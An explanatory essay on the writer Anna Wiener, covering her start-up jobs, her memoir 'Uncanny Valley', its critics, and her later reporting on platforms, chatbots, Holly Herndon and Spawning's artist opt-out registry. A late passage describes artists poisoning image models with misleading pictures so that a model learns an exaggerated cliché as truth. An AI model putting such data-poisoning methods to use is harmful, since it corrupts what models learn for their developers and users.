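# Anna Wiener on Silicon Valley culture and the AI industry

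## Start-up jobs and first essays, 2013 to 2018

Anna Wiener is an American writer who covers technology for The New Yorker. She came to the subject as an employee, working for three start-ups, two of them in San Francisco, from 2013 until about a year after the 2016 presidential election. She wrote about those jobs twice under the title "Uncanny Valley", in a 2016 piece for the literary magazine n+1 and in a 2020 memoir. Roboticists use the phrase for the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human, as The New Inquiry's *Life on Autopilot* notes in introducing an interview with her.

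Wiener grew up in Brooklyn and finished college in 2009. She told Kristin Iversen in *Anna Wiener*, a Literary Hub profile, that it was the worst year in recent memory for new graduates looking for work. She became an assistant at a New York literary agency, a job that paid $30,000 a year without benefits, according to *God Mode*, The Nation's review of her memoir. She went on five networking coffee dates before anyone sent her the listing, she recalled in The Paris Review's *Silicon Valley Hustling* (2020). She had no student loans, and she told Reese in *'My Browser History Was This Appalling Record of Someone Wasting Their Life'* (2020) that this was one of the privileges that let her go into publishing. After a few years there, the other jobs she was interviewing for were also assistant positions.

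Then she read an article about a start-up that had raised $3 million to offer a library of e-books for a monthly fee. She joined its team of four on a three-month trial, wrote website copy and bought the snacks. The founders let her go when the trial ended, but The Nation recounts that they also helped her get an interview at a San Francisco data analytics firm they found more exciting.

That firm hired her for customer support at about twice her agency pay. By 2014 she was twenty-six and earning $90,000, and some people there made six times as much. The firm's software could record any tap, swipe or typed entry on a website or app and report it to the company that ran it. Customers used the totals to see how people moved through their products, then adjusted the products so that more people got as far as spending money. Another feature, called "People", showed what an individual user had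 done, alongside that user's personal details, and let the customer send targeted messages. Wiener gave Reese the example of a company that picks out twenty-six-year-olds with iPhones who are active between 2 and 6 a.m. and suggests that they buy a gravity blanket. She said the analytics firm did not itself sell data while she was there. It came to bother her that most of the people in the records did not know that a third party was collecting their data, or that its employees might be able to look at it.

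After about two years she moved to an open-source start-up that ran a platform where programmers store and share code. Its staff worked largely from home. In 2016 she told n+1's podcast that more than half of the roughly 550 employees never reported to the San Francisco office, and that her own boss lived in Amsterdam. She did support work there too, and for a time reviewed reports of abusive posts. Wiener names neither San Francisco company in print, but Iversen identifies the second as GitHub, and other readers have identified the first as Mixpanel.

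Wiener's job in support affects how far her account can be trusted. The interviewer in Bookforum's *These companies can really infiltrate your identity* observes that colleagues regarded support as superfluous to the "real" work of executives and engineers. A support worker hears from customers all day and sits among the staff, so Wiener is a good witness to what the products did and how people in the office talked, but she was not present when investors and founders made their decisions.

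### Venture capital and the companies it paid for

Venture capitalists invest in young companies in exchange for a share of them. They expect many of these companies to fail, so their returns have to come from the rare one that grows enormous, and a company that promises only modest profits is of little use to them. They invest in rounds, starting with a small "seed" round that pays for the first months. Later rounds put in more money at a higher valuation if the company has grown. Investors get their money back at the "exit", when a bigger company buys the start-up or it sells shares to the public. People in the industry call a start-up valued at $1 billion or more a "unicorn", and they gossiped that Wiener's analytics firm would be the next one.

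Money can come early in this process, as it did for the e-book company. Wiener told The Paris Review that the idea had some value because nobody had yet worked out how to make a Netflix for e-books. It also mattered that the idea came from three charismatic men who had been to prestigious private colleges and had worked briefly at successful technology companies. Credentials also counted for support staff at the analytics firm. Its chief executive had left college to found it at nineteen or twenty, yet the firm came to ask for relevant experience or a degree from a "good college" in its advertisements for support jobs.

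In an interview with Emily Shen (2020) for The Harvard Advocate, Wiener described a start-up business model built on speed and scale, with monopoly "as a sort of endgame", and companies run by people who are learning to be a boss while still learning to be a person. Shen added that the route had become standard: seed money from Y Combinator, a program that funds and advises new start-ups, then a larger investor, then growth and an exit. Wiener thought Y Combinator's network made its members more insular because they kept confirming one another's ideas. As a small example of this sameness, she recalled her manager asking the team to list the five smartest people they knew, then asking why those people didn't work there. She thought this was peculiar to her office until a friend read the memoir and wrote to say that it had happened to her too, and Wiener guessed that every manager had read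 the same blog post.

Employees also have a stake in growth, because start-ups commonly pay part of their wages in stock options. These give employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, and are worth a great deal if the company succeeds and nothing if it doesn't. Reese reports that Wiener failed to get the equity her male colleagues had at the analytics firm, but she left her last technology job with about $200,000 after exercising options. People who made more often became "angel investors", who put their own money into new start-ups. Wiener found it funny that they regarded this as philanthropy, since the money went back to people like them.

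Wiener acknowledges limits to her account. She assumed that start-ups in heavily regulated fields such as finance were more businesslike, though she had never worked in one. She also told Jezebel that both of her San Francisco employers were doing well, unlike most venture-funded companies, and that staff at a successful company think it is succeeding because of something they did. Four years of support work at a start-up that was running out of money would have been different.

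This is also why Wiener doesn't name the companies in her work. She disliked how the names looked on the page, but she told Reese her main reason was that they didn't matter, because what happened to her could have happened at any of the companies.

### The n+1 piece

Wiener told Iversen that she had never thought of writing about technology, which was "just supposed to be my career", but she was already writing about other things. An early contributor's note, The Offing's *Anna Wiener*, mentions work for Gawker, Pacific Standard and The Paris Review's website. The New Republic's *Anna Wiener Latest Articles* begins in April 2015 with reviews of books by Renata Adler and others, on subjects including architecture and old Paris.

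The n+1 piece began when Dayna Tortorici, an editor at the magazine, stayed with Wiener in San Francisco. Tortorici was delighted to find a coffee shop where everyone seemed to be editing code, and she asked whether Wiener had written about any of this. Wiener said she had some material put away. Months later Tortorici offered her *Lean Out*, a critical collection of essays by women in the industry, to review. Wiener had little to say about it and asked to send something else. The magazine's Nikil Saval, who had visited many technology offices for a book on the history of the office, read the draft and found it true to what he had seen.

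Wiener then lost her nerve, because the people in the draft were friends or people she admired, and criticizing them felt like betrayal. She rewrote it in a softer tone, with more about her love life and less about work. Tortorici assembled the published version from both drafts and cut much of the hedging. Where Wiener had written that all this was making some kids "unfathomably rich", Tortorici wanted to cut the concession that followed, which was that they were technically not kids and that technically it was the shareholders who got rich.

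The piece published in n+1's twenty-fifth issue is hard to classify. It is written in the first person and the present tense, it identifies companies only by what they sell, and many of its characters are composites. "It's fiction," Wiener said on the podcast, while the magazine's notes for *Episode 26* (2016) call it both an essay and "a fictionalized account". It is therefore not a reliable record of what a particular person did on a particular day. It is better evidence of manners and speech, which its first readers recognized. The Billfold's *Crawling Out of “Uncanny Valley”* (2016) recommended it in May of that year as a piece everyone was already talking about; the writer had moved from a struggling literary nonprofit to a start-up and had caught herself telling a friend that she lacked the "emotional bandwidth" for a hard conversation. Pete Tosiello, who later interviewed Wiener for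 The Paris Review, first wrote to her in 2016 because the piece matched his own experience of working eighty-hour weeks at a failing data start-up in New York. Both had worked in such places, so their agreement is some evidence that the portrayal was accurate, though people who had been happy there had less reason to respond.

Tortorici believed that only one n+1 piece had ever circulated more widely online than Wiener's, the closing statements of the Russian protest group Pussy Riot from their 2012 trial. Wiener was astonished, because she had assumed that East Coast readers would not care and that nobody in the industry would see it. She thought it spread because other writing about technology either mocked the industry, ignoring how sincerely people believed in their work, or promoted it, because the trade press needed access. Tortorici thought people responded because those who manage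 their image on a screen all day are not used to someone describing them as bodies in an office, eating snacks.

Tortorici encouraged her to go on with the subject. Wiener had not enjoyed writing anything so much in a while, and she kept going. The election that November made the project feel urgent. She told Iversen that a period she had expected to last forever suddenly seemed to be ending, and that she wanted to document it before it was gone. She was still working in the industry at the time.

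### "Only Human" and the transhumanists

Three months after the election, The New Republic published Wiener's *Only Human*, her first long piece on what people in and around the industry believe rather than how they work. It reviews *To Be a Machine*, a book by the Dublin writer Mark O'Connell about transhumanism, the belief that technology should be used to overcome human limits, including aging and death. Wiener worked from O'Connell's interviews with transhumanists and added her own knowledge of the California around them.

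Wiener begins with the Extropians, a Californian subculture that Wired introduced to its readers in October 1994. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to decay, and were individualist, rationalist and loosely libertarian. They expected to become more than human, with enlarged minds and bodies, and to store their brains as downloads. They had a special handshake and called their gatherings "Extropaganzas". According to an article in their magazine, a person would be able to become a lion, a tree or the coat of paint on a ceiling. Their institute closed in 2006.

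By early 2017, according to Wiener, the ideas had attracted money. Google co-founder Larry Page had put $750 million into Calico, an anti-aging laboratory, and the investor Peter Thiel was looking into blood transfusions for the same purpose. Google had hired Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that artificial intelligence will let people transcend biology, as a director of engineering. Wiener comments that the future has always been lucrative, "the more abstract, the better".

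She sorts the people in O'Connell's book into two camps. One wants to free the person from the body. Max More, who co-founded Extropianism, runs the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona, which freezes corpses, or only heads, in the hope that someone will learn to revive them. Alcor then held 149 "patients", nearly 70 percent of them male, and regarded them as suspended rather than dead. The youngest was a two-year-old who had died of brain cancer, and her parents planned to be frozen too. Randal Koene hopes to do without the body through "mind uploading", which means running a copy of a mind on some other material. He told O'Connell that the change might not be much of a shock, since a good kayaker feels the kayak as part of his body.

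The other camp wants to keep the body alive. Its best-known member is Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who regards death as a disease to cure and whose nonprofit has taken money from Thiel. He popularized the idea of "longevity escape velocity", the point at which research adds more than a year to life expectancy each year, so that a person's expected date of death recedes faster than they approach it. To avoid death, that rate would have to be sustained indefinitely, and Wiener cites no research that has come near it.

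She writes that nothing so far suggests anyone will ever revive a frozen body, and that uploading a mind into a new one remains a dream. She spends more time on how old the wish is. Californians have sold diets and self-improvement for generations, and she sees the products that investors were then backing as more of the same, made to seem new by good web design. The meal-replacement drink Soylent looks to her a lot like SlimFast, and "nootropics", pills for mental performance, tend to contain caffeine and a substance found in green tea.

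Her main objection is that transhumanism exempts its followers "from their debt to the present", which she considers a moral failing. She quotes Bill Gates, who found it egocentric for rich people to pay for longer lives while malaria and tuberculosis persist, and she asks what would happen to politics if baby boomers could vote for another fifty years. Transhumanists have no developed answer, and she expects Silicon Valley companies to build first and deal with the consequences afterward, as they usually do.

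This complaint is fair to Alcor but fits de Grey less well, because his foundation, as Wiener reports, researches heart disease and Alzheimer's, which people have now. Elsewhere in the review she partly concedes the point, writing that sanitation, better health care and affordable prosthetics have already delivered part of what the Extropians wanted, and that most of the money goes to what is "simply biotech". She seems to like Miguel Nicolelis best of the people in the book. He is a neuroscientist who built a robotic exoskeleton controlled by brain activity, which could help paralyzed people move, and showed it at the 2014 World Cup. He doubts that anyone will ever transmit the essence of being human from one brain to another.

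Wiener finds something sad in the movement, but she could not blame people for wanting more life. She was writing just after the election, when imagining any future felt indulgent to her. She ends by citing the critic N. Katherine Hayles, who hoped in 1999 for a use of information technology that accepted mortality and the body's dependence on the material world.

Her other reviews for the magazine also tend to favor technology on a human scale and an internet that companies had not yet closed off. In 2016 she wrote about Ellen Ullman, a programmer turned novelist with a radical vision of what Silicon Valley could be, and about Virginia Heffernan's argument that the internet is a work of art. In 2018 she reviewed Claire L. Evans's history of the women who helped make the internet, which The New Republic presented as a bittersweet reminder that it "used to be freer and more fun". Ullman's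 influence is the easiest to trace. Two decades earlier, she had warned that the internet would bring a "suburbanization of existence", and a reviewer quoted in WBUR's *Exploring the Uncanny Valley of Tech Startup Culture* (2020) introduced Wiener's memoir with that phrase. By then Wiener had made a similar comparison, telling Jezebel that being online felt like being stuck in a mall and unable to find the door.

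## The memoir "Uncanny Valley" and its critics, 2020

Wiener's memoir came out on January 14, 2020. It runs from her last months at the literary agency to the 2016 election, with a short epilogue about leaving the industry. The New Yorker had published an extract in 2019. *A Stranger in Silicon Valley* (Bergman, 2020) cites the extract as "Four Years in Startups", while Wiener lists it on her website as "Girl, Disrupted".

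Unlike the n+1 piece, the memoir is nonfiction. In HuffPost's *'Uncanny Valley' Reveals What It's Really Like To Work In Tech*, Wiener explained that she had considered writing a novel but feared readers would take it for satire or decide that she didn't know what she was talking about. She drew on emails and notes to herself from the time. In Jezebel's *Anna Wiener on Uncanny Valley*, she said she had also interviewed many old coworkers and that everyone she names had read and edited their own sections, though the minor figures are composites. Several coworkers had signed restrictive agreements with their former employers. Wiener told Gilson, in *‘Success would require certain compromises I didn’t want to make’*, that she left out many damning stories because the details would have exposed the people who told them. The memoir is therefore better evidence than the n+1 piece, and it probably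 understates the worst of what she heard.

### Devotion, rank and sexism

The chief executive of the analytics firm would tell his staff, "We are at war," and ask, "Are you Down For The Cause?" The initials DFTC stood in metal letters in the conference room, as Alice Robb recounts in the New Statesman. Being down for the cause meant putting the company first, which Bergman translates as a willingness to do unpaid work outside one's job description. The phrase was the office's highest compliment, and The Nation notes that it also served as a reprimand. When Wiener asked for a raise to cover extra duties, her manager refused, telling her, "You're doing this because you care," and she went on doing the work. Cleveland Review of Books' *The Silicon Guide to The Purpose-Driven Life* (2020) singles out this scene. Officially, the cause was a set of ordinary targets, such as more clicks and better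 efficiency. Eryn Loeb's review in Guernica highlights the larger goal that Wiener saw behind them, a world that ran on data and left people no decisions to make. Unlike the targets, the demand that employees care had no upper limit, because they could never prove that they cared enough.

Support staff showed this devotion while ranking near the bottom of the office. When Wiener was promoted, her manager described a male colleague as strategic and said her strength was that she loved the customers. Wiener writes that she wanted "a team of tender hearts" in support, while the chief executive wanted a team of machines. She told Shen and Lasky of The Harvard Advocate that calling such work "soft" is a way to devalue what women and minorities do. She also admitted that she had played up her maternal manner, which people liked, because it made her feel valued.

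Who got rich also depended on rank. An employee who leaves a start-up usually has a limited time to exercise her options, and needs cash to buy the shares. The Rumpus' *Tech Is Boring* retells what happened when Microsoft bought GitHub. Some employees made a fortune, but others, largely women in nontechnical jobs, had earned too little to save the money they needed. A few had been promised extra time, but the board vetoed it. Wiener had emptied her savings to buy her shares when she quit. "Systems do work as designed," she comments. The remark is justified because the reader can follow each step from a lower salary to a lost windfall.

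The founder who ran the analytics firm was twenty-five. He was a vindictive micromanager who once made Wiener cry in a meeting. His staff brought him customer feedback "like dogs mouthing tennis balls", and he ignored it. Employees had nobody to take complaints about him to. One thing Wiener wanted from her next employer was a system of accountability, and "any system would do". Her interviewer at Bookforum remarked that most of the companies she describes seemed to lack reporting lines, real management or a human resources department.

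Wiener was the fourth woman in a company of twenty and later one of six in a company of fifty. One colleague had a smartwatch app showing a woman's bouncing breasts, and another kept a list ranking the women in the office, according to The Lily's *Silicon Valley is even more sexist than you think*. After a company happy hour, a coworker tried to grope her in a cab. When a male colleague verbally harassed her, a manager told her "that's just who he is". She writes that sexism did not define the workplace but was everywhere, "like wallpaper, like air". She told Jezebel that she had been lucky compared with women she knew, and that some editors who read her book proposal seemed to wish she had suffered more harassment. Her offices seem to have been typical. By Robb's figures, women held 18 percent of executive posts at the top American technology companies, and men owned 91 percent of the equity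 in Silicon Valley.

### What the analytics firm could see

In a 2009 application to Y Combinator, quoted in The White Review's *Anna Wiener’s ‘Uncanny Valley’*, the founder promised clients a record of what users did instead of just a count of the pages they opened. Once a client had built the tool into its website or app, the analytics firm received and stored what users did there. The client could start with the totals, narrow them to a group, and then look at one person in the "People" feature. The tool kept recording how users responded to whatever the client did next. Users might learn of this from the terms of service. Wiener told Reese that a mature company's terms almost always disclose that it collects data, but don't necessarily name the outside firm whose tool collects it.

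A setting called "God mode" let support staff see the data that clients had gathered, so they could diagnose problems. They could also have looked up lovers, relatives and coworkers in the records of dating apps, shopping services, fitness trackers and travel sites. The company expected them not to, so users' privacy depended largely on employees' restraint. Wiener had heard that employees at a ride-hailing company searched its records to follow the movements of celebrities and politicians. She told Jezebel that broad access is useful at a small company, where anyone may have to fix a problem, and that the smaller the company, the more likely it is that everyone can see everything.

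Wiener did not see any of this as surveillance at first. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much the American government was collecting about people's communications, some of it from technology companies. Wiener writes that her colleagues rarely talked about the news. Electric Literature's *The Tech World Is So Embarrassing* quotes her line that they thought they "were just helping developers make better apps". A coworker she calls Noah began to describe the product to her as a surveillance tool. At the opera she asked a friend who campaigned for digital rights whether she worked at a surveillance company. "What a great question," he said. "I thought you'd never ask." A former coworker told her over lunch, "Come on, we worked at a surveillance company." The Nation reports that a former coworker also reasoned that a single subpoena might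 have made them collaborate with intelligence agencies.

The Nation's reviewer finds these passages illuminating but thinks they sometimes come close to conspiracy theory. The coworker presents the subpoena as hypothetical, which it is. Wiener was more careful when Reese asked whether she would call the firm a surveillance company. "Yes, but indirectly," she said. She compared it with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested voters' information and sold campaigns the promise of psychological profiles. Her employer did not follow people from one client's app to another's, but a client could have done something similar inside its own app. Wiener assumed that a campaign that paid enough would have had an account manager to help it. She does not know what clients did with their data, or whether any sold it. "Surveillance" is a fair word for the People feature and for God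 mode, since each allowed a stranger to watch an identifiable person without that person's knowledge. The word fits the aggregate reports less well, and Wiener says she found those fascinating to read.

### "I should have seen a system"

The memoir names almost no companies. Facebook is "the social network everyone hated" and Microsoft is a "highly litigious Seattle-based conglomerate". Wiener thought the names did not matter. She told Jezebel that a company's name brings to mind the latest news about it, and that she didn't know how long these companies would last. She also wanted readers to think about what a company does rather than its brand. J. Oliver Conroy, in the Washington Examiner's *Valley girl*, calls the device partly a legal workaround. Wiener says it was purely stylistic, and it would have been poor legal protection anyway, since The Rumpus's reviewer could name all three of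 her employers. Robb enjoyed it until about the thirteenth mention of the social network everyone hated, and near the end of the book was still guessing which conglomerate was the litigious one. The descriptions can make it harder for readers outside the industry to understand what a company does.

Wiener once told her friend Moira Weigel, also a writer, that Mark Zuckerberg must want to be a great man of history. Weigel replied that if he did not exist, the industry would invent him. Wiener repeated Weigel's reply in several interviews because it described her own mistake of spending years studying the personalities of powerful men.

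"I was looking for stories," Wiener writes near the end of the memoir. "I should have seen a system." She had sympathized with the chief executive who made her cry, imagining the burden on a twenty-five-year-old who was responsible for other adults' livelihoods and surrounded by investors who had chosen him and did not like to admit defeat. This may all have been true, but it also gave her a reason to put up with him. She also found a way to explain unequal pay. The analytics firm at first offered her no equity but immediately offered it to a less qualified man in the same role, she told The Lily. For years she attributed this to coding he had done on the side, until a friend told her in about 2017 that it was just sexism.

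Wiener also admits to less flattering motives. She writes that her fascination with entrepreneurs was a failed attempt to ease her guilt about taking part in "a globally extractive project". She had felt safer inside the industry and preferred "to be on the side that did the watching". Jennifer Schaffer singles out this last confession in a review excerpted in e-flux's *A Memoir from Inside Big Tech's "Uncanny Valley"*.

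Wiener does not think her coworkers meant harm. She told Jezebel that they lived in a small world where people knew little history and kept telling themselves that they were doing the right thing. High salaries made people content, she told Bookforum, and some Facebook employees had assured her that they could do more good by staying than by leaving. Visas, debt and dependents kept others in their jobs. She told The Paris Review about an engineer who had a doctorate in musicology and was an expert on medieval choral music, and she doubted that this person would have been a programmer in a different economy. Start-ups also hire many young people who have barely worked anywhere else. It feels good to belong to a small club with a mission, she told Gilson, especially when the company is doing well.

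Few of those constraints applied to her. She told Gilson that she had citizenship, a degree and a large social network, and that she stayed because she was "insecure, and scared". In the memoir, she writes that she thought of herself as disposable, since plenty of people could do what she did. She told Goldstein (2020), in *The Stories Silicon Valley Tells Itself in Order to Live*, that by the end she had stopped believing in the mission and treated her job like a job. She said she "didn't leave on heroic terms". She left once she could make a living as a writer, and would otherwise probably still have been at a start-up. She is harder on people who could leave. She told The Lily that she did not know why people with other job options, no visa to protect and no dependents were still working at Facebook.

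### What the critics objected to

Bergman, writing in Jewish Currents, admires Wiener's powers of observation but thinks her cool style prevents the critique she wanted to make. Wiener had told The Guardian she hoped the book would be politically useful. Yet when she sees a woman screaming in the street in a torn T-shirt with a consumer-electronics company's logo, she records the sight and moves on. Gig workers and the factory workers who make the industry's devices hardly appear. The explanations Wiener does offer can be thin. She calls her faith in arrogant young men "a global affliction", and Bergman objects that this does not explain how those men consolidated their power. Robb has a similar complaint. Wiener mentions women who set up "systems of gender reparations" with their male partners, and Robb would gladly have read several pages about how these worked.

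Wiener anticipated this criticism, writing in the memoir, "Maybe I wasn't a systems thinker." She told The Lily that she is more comfortable on the edge of her own experience, and she told Iversen that she had imagined explaining the period to her children, which gave her some distance from it. These remarks explain the style but don't answer Bergman. The scenes about stock options and God mode are a better reply because their detail shows how the system worked. One could also argue, as Pearl does in *In the Shadow of the Valley*, that the book is exactly what it claims to be, the story of Wiener's experiences. That excuses her for leaving out the factories, but it doesn't justify her generalizations about the world, and Bergman is right about those.

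Bergman also points out that the book's harshest verdicts come from other people, such as the GitHub colleague who compared the money from the sale to a conflict diamond. The memoir leaves out the n+1 piece, although Wiener wrote and published it during the years the book covers. She told The Lily that by the end she felt split between working in the industry and reporting on it, even though her employer never objected. Readers of the memoir alone learn little about this, which is a serious gap in a book about complicity.

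Reason's *Uncanny Valley*, a short review in the libertarian magazine, argues that Wiener was too junior to indict a whole industry and that she benefited from it herself. Wiener partly agrees; she told Iversen that "you can only see what you see". She also told Bookforum that most accounts of Silicon Valley come from founders and executives who want to give business advice and flatter themselves, and that she wanted to describe an average employee who had believed in the industry and then left. Reason's reviewer thinks she is at her best on Snowden and her own firm's data collection, which she knew about through her support job. The objection that she was too junior holds against her broader claims about what technology leaders have done to the world, but it has little force against her account of what a support worker could look up or who missed out on shares.

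Other readers valued Wiener's low vantage point. The Nation's reviewer calls the book a valuable primary document, and the Los Angeles Times, in an extract on LitLovers, recommended it to policymakers. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who chose it for a Five Books list, praised its portrait of people trying not to admit to themselves that they are part of the surveillance industry. That portrait is also the best answer to The White Review's reviewer, who thinks that Wiener saw the problem too late and that her indifference to data collection was reckless as well as naive. Her indifference may have been reckless, but a narrator who had understood everything in 2013 could not have shown how an office full of intelligent people managed not to think about data collection.

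Conroy calls the memoir "curiously bloodless" and wrongly complains that if Wiener had eccentric coworkers, we don't meet them. Robb mentions a colleague who identified as a Japanese raccoon dog and wore a tail to work, and Bergman lists others who went barefoot or dressed in fetish gear. Robb's complaint that Wiener introduces such people and then drops them is more accurate.

The criticism Wiener took most seriously is that she flatters powerful people. She told Shen and Lasky that critics were right to raise it, and that a structural view can excuse people who faced few constraints. She was deliberately generous because she wanted people in the industry to read the book and thought they ignored indictments. They did read it, and women from technology companies told her at readings that it matched their experience. The Rumpus's reviewer, who had worked at a start-up at nineteen, suspects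 that the book was popular around San Francisco partly because readers enjoyed admitting guilt without having to do anything about it. Schaffer likewise expected readers to recognize themselves "without feeling indicted".

Wiener was more specific about remedies in interviews. She told Bookforum that she supported regulation and seats for employees on company boards. In HuffPost, she suggested collective ownership of data and blamed non-disparagement agreements and forced arbitration for keeping people quiet. The memoir places some hope in workers who would risk their jobs, but The Nation notes that it touches only briefly on unions. The Rumpus's reviewer went to hear Wiener at a bookstore, hoping to ask what could be done, but never got the chance. Wiener made the audience laugh by saying "Tech is boring" and mentioned regulation and workers' leverage in passing.

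## Reporting for The New Yorker, from online platforms to A.I. companions

Wiener was already a contributing writer for The New Yorker when the memoir came out. She has written for the magazine about the people who make sound effects for films and about how the San Francisco bakery Tartine grew into an international brand with the help of real estate. But most of her reporting is about technology companies, and often starts with what a company claims to be.

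Hipcamp, which Wiener wrote about in 2019, is a mild case. Landowners use it to rent out tent sites, cabins and treehouses. Its founder, Alyssa Ravasio, believes that "we can use recreation to power the restoration of our ecosystems", as quoted in REI's *Find Your Next Adventure with Hipcamp*. The bookings could also serve conservation, depending on what landowners do with the money. Either way, Hipcamp's fees give it a reason to want more campers.

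In July 2020 Wiener wrote about Section 230, the 1996 American law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and leaves them free to remove posts. Pixel Envy's *The Wild Wild Web* quotes passages in which Wiener describes social media companies, which liked to present themselves as neutral hosts, as having their own ideas of right and wrong. Under pressure from its users, Pinterest had begun blocking certain searches and fingerprinting anti-vaccination images to keep them off the site. Twitter had separate rules for threats, violent extremism and hateful conduct, and filtered more aggressively in Germany, where the law bans neo-Nazi content.

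Wiener was wary of repealing the law. She thought people who wanted to punish Facebook tended to forget Reddit, Yelp and the nature-spotting site iNaturalist, which would have nothing to show without their users' posts. She suspected that moderation was the wrong target. Drawing on the economist Nick Srnicek, she argued that a platform becomes more valuable to users and advertisers as more people join, which pushes it toward monopoly, and one company's rules then govern a large share of public speech. Advertising makes this worse because controversy keeps people posting, and posts produce the data that advertisers want. "From this perspective, Donald Trump is an ideal user of Twitter," she wrote. Pixel Envy's writer had been trying to write the same article and had reached a similar conclusion. The argument is more structural than anything in the memoir she had published six months earlier,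 and it partly answers Bergman's complaint that she observed the industry without explaining it.

The newsletter company Substack promised writers a better future for the media. In a December 2020 essay, Wiener asked whether anyone should want that future and what sort of company Substack was. The magazine's summary, reproduced by Longform, describes it as a software company that had made itself hard to categorize by "mimicking some of the functions of newsrooms". The category matters because a software company can say that it only supplies the tools and so disclaim the responsibility a newsroom has for what it prints. Wiener discussed Substack's claims again with Paris Marx, the host of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, as well as the tech industry's wish for a "frictionless" world.

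Wiener's 2022 piece on money in the metaverse came after Facebook renamed itself Meta and promised a shared virtual world for work and leisure. People were already spending more than $80 billion a year on virtual goods in video games. Gaming scholars had argued that play lets people try out new identities, and Wiener added that it also seems to train them to be constant consumers. She was cautious about predicting whether the metaverse would succeed because she considered other people's desires a mystery.

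### "The Age of Chat"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Wiener published "The Age of Chat" in June 2023. In the essay, she asks who writes the script when software imitates conversation, a natural question for someone who had spent years writing friendly customer-support messages on a company's behalf.

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, one of the earliest chatbots. It followed rules for spotting a keyword in what a user typed and returning a phrase he had prepared, often a question. A modern chatbot generates its replies with a large language model instead of choosing from prepared phrases. Its developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it by people who never expected anyone to use their writing this way. The developer then pays people to write sample answers and to judge which of the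 model's answers are better, and trains it further on those judgments. Finally, the company that offers the chatbot adds standing instructions about its name, manner and limits.

So nobody writes a particular reply, but many people have influenced it, and the user sees none of them. One of Wiener's two later pieces on AI is about Holly Herndon, who wanted a say for people whose work goes into the training data. The other is about users of A.I. companions, who have become attached to the characters that result.

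### Holly Herndon

Herndon is an experimental composer who sang in church and choirs in East Tennessee before earning a doctorate at Stanford, according to Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*. She has worked with machine learning since about 2016, much of the time with her partner, the artist Mat Dryhurst. In Wiener's profile, *Infinite Art* (2023), the couple discuss Mary's "embedding" while visiting Torreciudad, a Catholic shrine in Spain. Its collection of Virgin Marys from many countries includes a Black Mary from Senegal in an ornate blue and gold gown.

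Wiener explains that embeddings "distill data down to concepts", which is how an image generator can handle a request for a Cubist cat in a hot-dog costume. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word or a picture. The numbers work like coordinates, and training adjusts them until things that resemble each other, or appear in similar contexts, lie close together. The Marys at Torreciudad differ in material, color and dress, but a model trained on enough such figures would place them near one another, and a prompt containing "Mary" would steer the generator toward that region. Wiener writes that something "ineffable but essential" made them all recognizable as the same figure. The scene illustrates the idea well, though "essential" slightly overstates what the software captures, since an embedding reflects whatever the training examples had in common, including clichés.

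Herndon has made herself into this kind of material with Holly+, an AI clone of her voice that anyone can use to sing as her. The Whitney Museum's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst* calls the project optimistic and explains the couple's phrase "vocal sovereignty", the idea that artists should be protected but still able to benefit from such tools. This sets Herndon apart from artists who want nothing to do with AI. She is also an unusual subject for Wiener, who had mostly written about founders who were young men backed by investors, because she is both a founder and one of the people whose work the technology uses.

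She and Dryhurst call this way of making art "spawning". Herndon told New Suns that they wanted to distinguish it from sampling, in which a musician reuses part of an existing recording. In spawning, a model learns the features of a style and can then produce any amount of new sound in that style. A musician who recognizes a sample of their work can ask for a fee, but a generated song need not contain an identifiable piece of anyone's recording. Artists who want control therefore have to get it before the model is trained.

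### What became of the consent scheme

The couple co-founded a company, also called Spawning, to give artists that control. Its two aims, according to Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus*, were to let rights holders decide how AI developers use their work and to find ways to pay them.

The scheme depended on how developers obtain pictures. A large training set such as LAION-5B, which a German nonprofit compiled, is a list of web addresses. A developer downloads the list and runs a program that copies the image at each address. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* notes that the list contains no images, so an illustrator cannot open it and look for her drawings. Spawning built a search site, Have I Been Trained, that followed the links and displayed the pictures. An artist who found her work could add it to a Do Not Train Registry, and someone with a website could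 register the whole domain. A developer who consulted the registry would skip those entries. Because many models draw on the same few datasets, one entry could in principle keep a picture out of all those models.

Developers who checked for permission at all usually did so when they collected the data, by reading a site's robots.txt, a file that lists the pages search engines should leave alone. Training can follow months or years later. In *Reflections on the Hamburg Court’s Ruling on LAION*, Spawning argued that developers should check again before training, so that artists could still object after their work was collected. The company also proposed a file called ai.txt, in which a site's owner could set rules specifically for AI training. The campaign group TCAI urged developers to adopt such signals and named Stability, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in connection with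 Spawning's early version.

A registry of addresses doesn't automatically cover copies. If a fan reposts a drawing, the copy has a new address, which the artist has to find and register too. The alternative is to attach the permission to the image file so that it travels with the picture. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* acknowledges that this method requires artists to label every file, which is laborious for work already online, and that X and Pinterest strip the labels out.

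Spawning also helped websites identify and frustrate the programs that harvest images, through its Kudurru network. Some artists hoped to go further and "poison" the models with misleading pictures. In a text for the Whitney Museum, Herndon and Dryhurst report that this may not work well for established concepts, and they suspect that developers would filter out pictures that strayed too far from what a model already associates with Herndon. They suggest exaggerating the model's clichéd image of her instead, until the model learns the exaggeration as the truth. This is a clever idea for an artist as well known as Herndon, but it wouldn't work for an illustrator about whom the models have learned too little to form a cliché.

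By 2026 the scheme had not become the standard its founders wanted. A profile of the *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* in a catalog of data-licensing projects describes the public site as under maintenance and says the registry works only when developers choose to honor it. */ai.txt*, by the press-standards body IPTC, reports that four of 502 publishers had the file on their websites, including the Danish newspapers Politiken and Ekstra Bladet. The count covers news publishers and only one of Spawning's tools, so it reveals little about how many artists used the registry. But news publishers have lawyers and technical staff, and if so few of them used ai.txt, few others are likely to have done so.

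Competition is part of the reason. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* lists at least ten ways for a publisher to refuse AI training, and they are not always consistent. European law gives such refusals some force if they are machine-readable. Britain considered an opt-out system, possibly with a do-not-train registry, but shelved the proposal. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, respondents to the government's consultation thought individual creators could not possibly opt out across every platform and every copy, and considered the existing tools insufficient.

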